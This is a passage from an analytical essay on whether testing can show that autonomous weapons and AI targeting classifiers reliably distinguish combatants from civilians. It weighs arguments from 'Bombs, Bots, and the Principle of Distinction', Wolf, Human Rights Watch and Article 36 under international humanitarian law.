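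The claim about stated conditions matters most to a commander, and testers can support it reasonably well if they state the conditions precisely. The army can check a claim limited to "summer, daylight, this road, these sensors, no more than one ambulance for every 20 troop carriers", and new events can make it out of date. "95% accurate on military vehicles" is too vague for either, because it leaves out nearly everything the figure depends on.

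A classifier tracks status in general if its output changes whenever status changes and stays the same when only appearance changes. No classifier can do this if a change of status sometimes leaves the sensor data it receives unchanged. A better test would not help, because the claim that such a classifier tracks status is false, not just unproven. Even if every change of status left some trace in the data, a finite test could not cover every disguise an enemy might invent.

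### Whether performance under known conditions is enough

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law regulates attacks rather than weapons in the abstract, so a weapon with known limits can be lawful in some places and unlawful in others. A system that confuses tanks with bulldozers might be acceptable in an empty desert but not near a building site.

Its main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. The attacker could drop a bomb that would kill everyone inside, or send an armed drone that recognises combat dress well and weapons less well. The drone would probably kill three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the attacker may use the drone, and must choose it over the bomb because it kills fewer civilians.

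Critics can object that the drone would select cleaners and secretaries as targets, whereas the bomb would kill them incidentally. The article replies that the drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone, and that the person who uses either weapon is attacking the command centre. The ICRC would probably not accept this, because it holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful.

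The example is persuasive as an argument about saving lives, but largely because the alternative is a bomb that kills everyone. The argument would be much weaker if soldiers could enter the building or the attacker could wait until the cleaners had gone home. It also assumes that the attacker knows the drone will kill three to five civilians rather than fifteen. That estimate has to come from tests in similar buildings, with similar people carrying similar objects.

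Wolf also thinks limited use can be lawful, but writes about systems that propose targets to a person. An army would have to establish how often the proposals are wrong, and then take every feasible step to reduce the errors. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 200 are civilians. A measure that halves the errors removes 100 civilians from the list, so the army would need a very strong military reason not to take it. If only 10 are civilians, the same measure removes 5, and a weaker reason could be enough. Wolf suggests that attacks could be indiscriminate if the error rate is extremely high and the operators do not correct it, but does not set a figure.

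Human Rights Watch denies that current testing can adequately show whether a model tracks combatant status. It wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet conditions that include reliable data, explainable systems and meaningful human control. It argues that trials and simulations reveal only some of the ways a system can fail, that engineers often cannot explain an output, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. It also objects to replacing legal judgement with statistical inference, because an operator may be unable to tell when an inference is wrong. Its research in Gaza found that four digital tools used by Israel, some of them with AI, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

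In *Targeting people* (2019), Article 36, a campaign group named after the Protocol's article on weapons reviews, proposes a rule based on the type of target. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people by matching sensor data to stored profiles, but does not think this ban would address all the dangers of autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch is right that results from one war may not carry over to another, and this applies directly to any model that has learned markings. That is a reason to limit a test result to the conditions of the test, but those conditions may still hold when the model is used. They may hold for years for a missile-defence system at sea, but they could change in an afternoon for a classifier that sorts people by their clothing near a town, if refugees arrive or a unit runs out of uniforms. Someone would have to notice the change and stop using the classifier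 before it made its next mistake, and neither Wolf nor *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains in detail how an army would do that.
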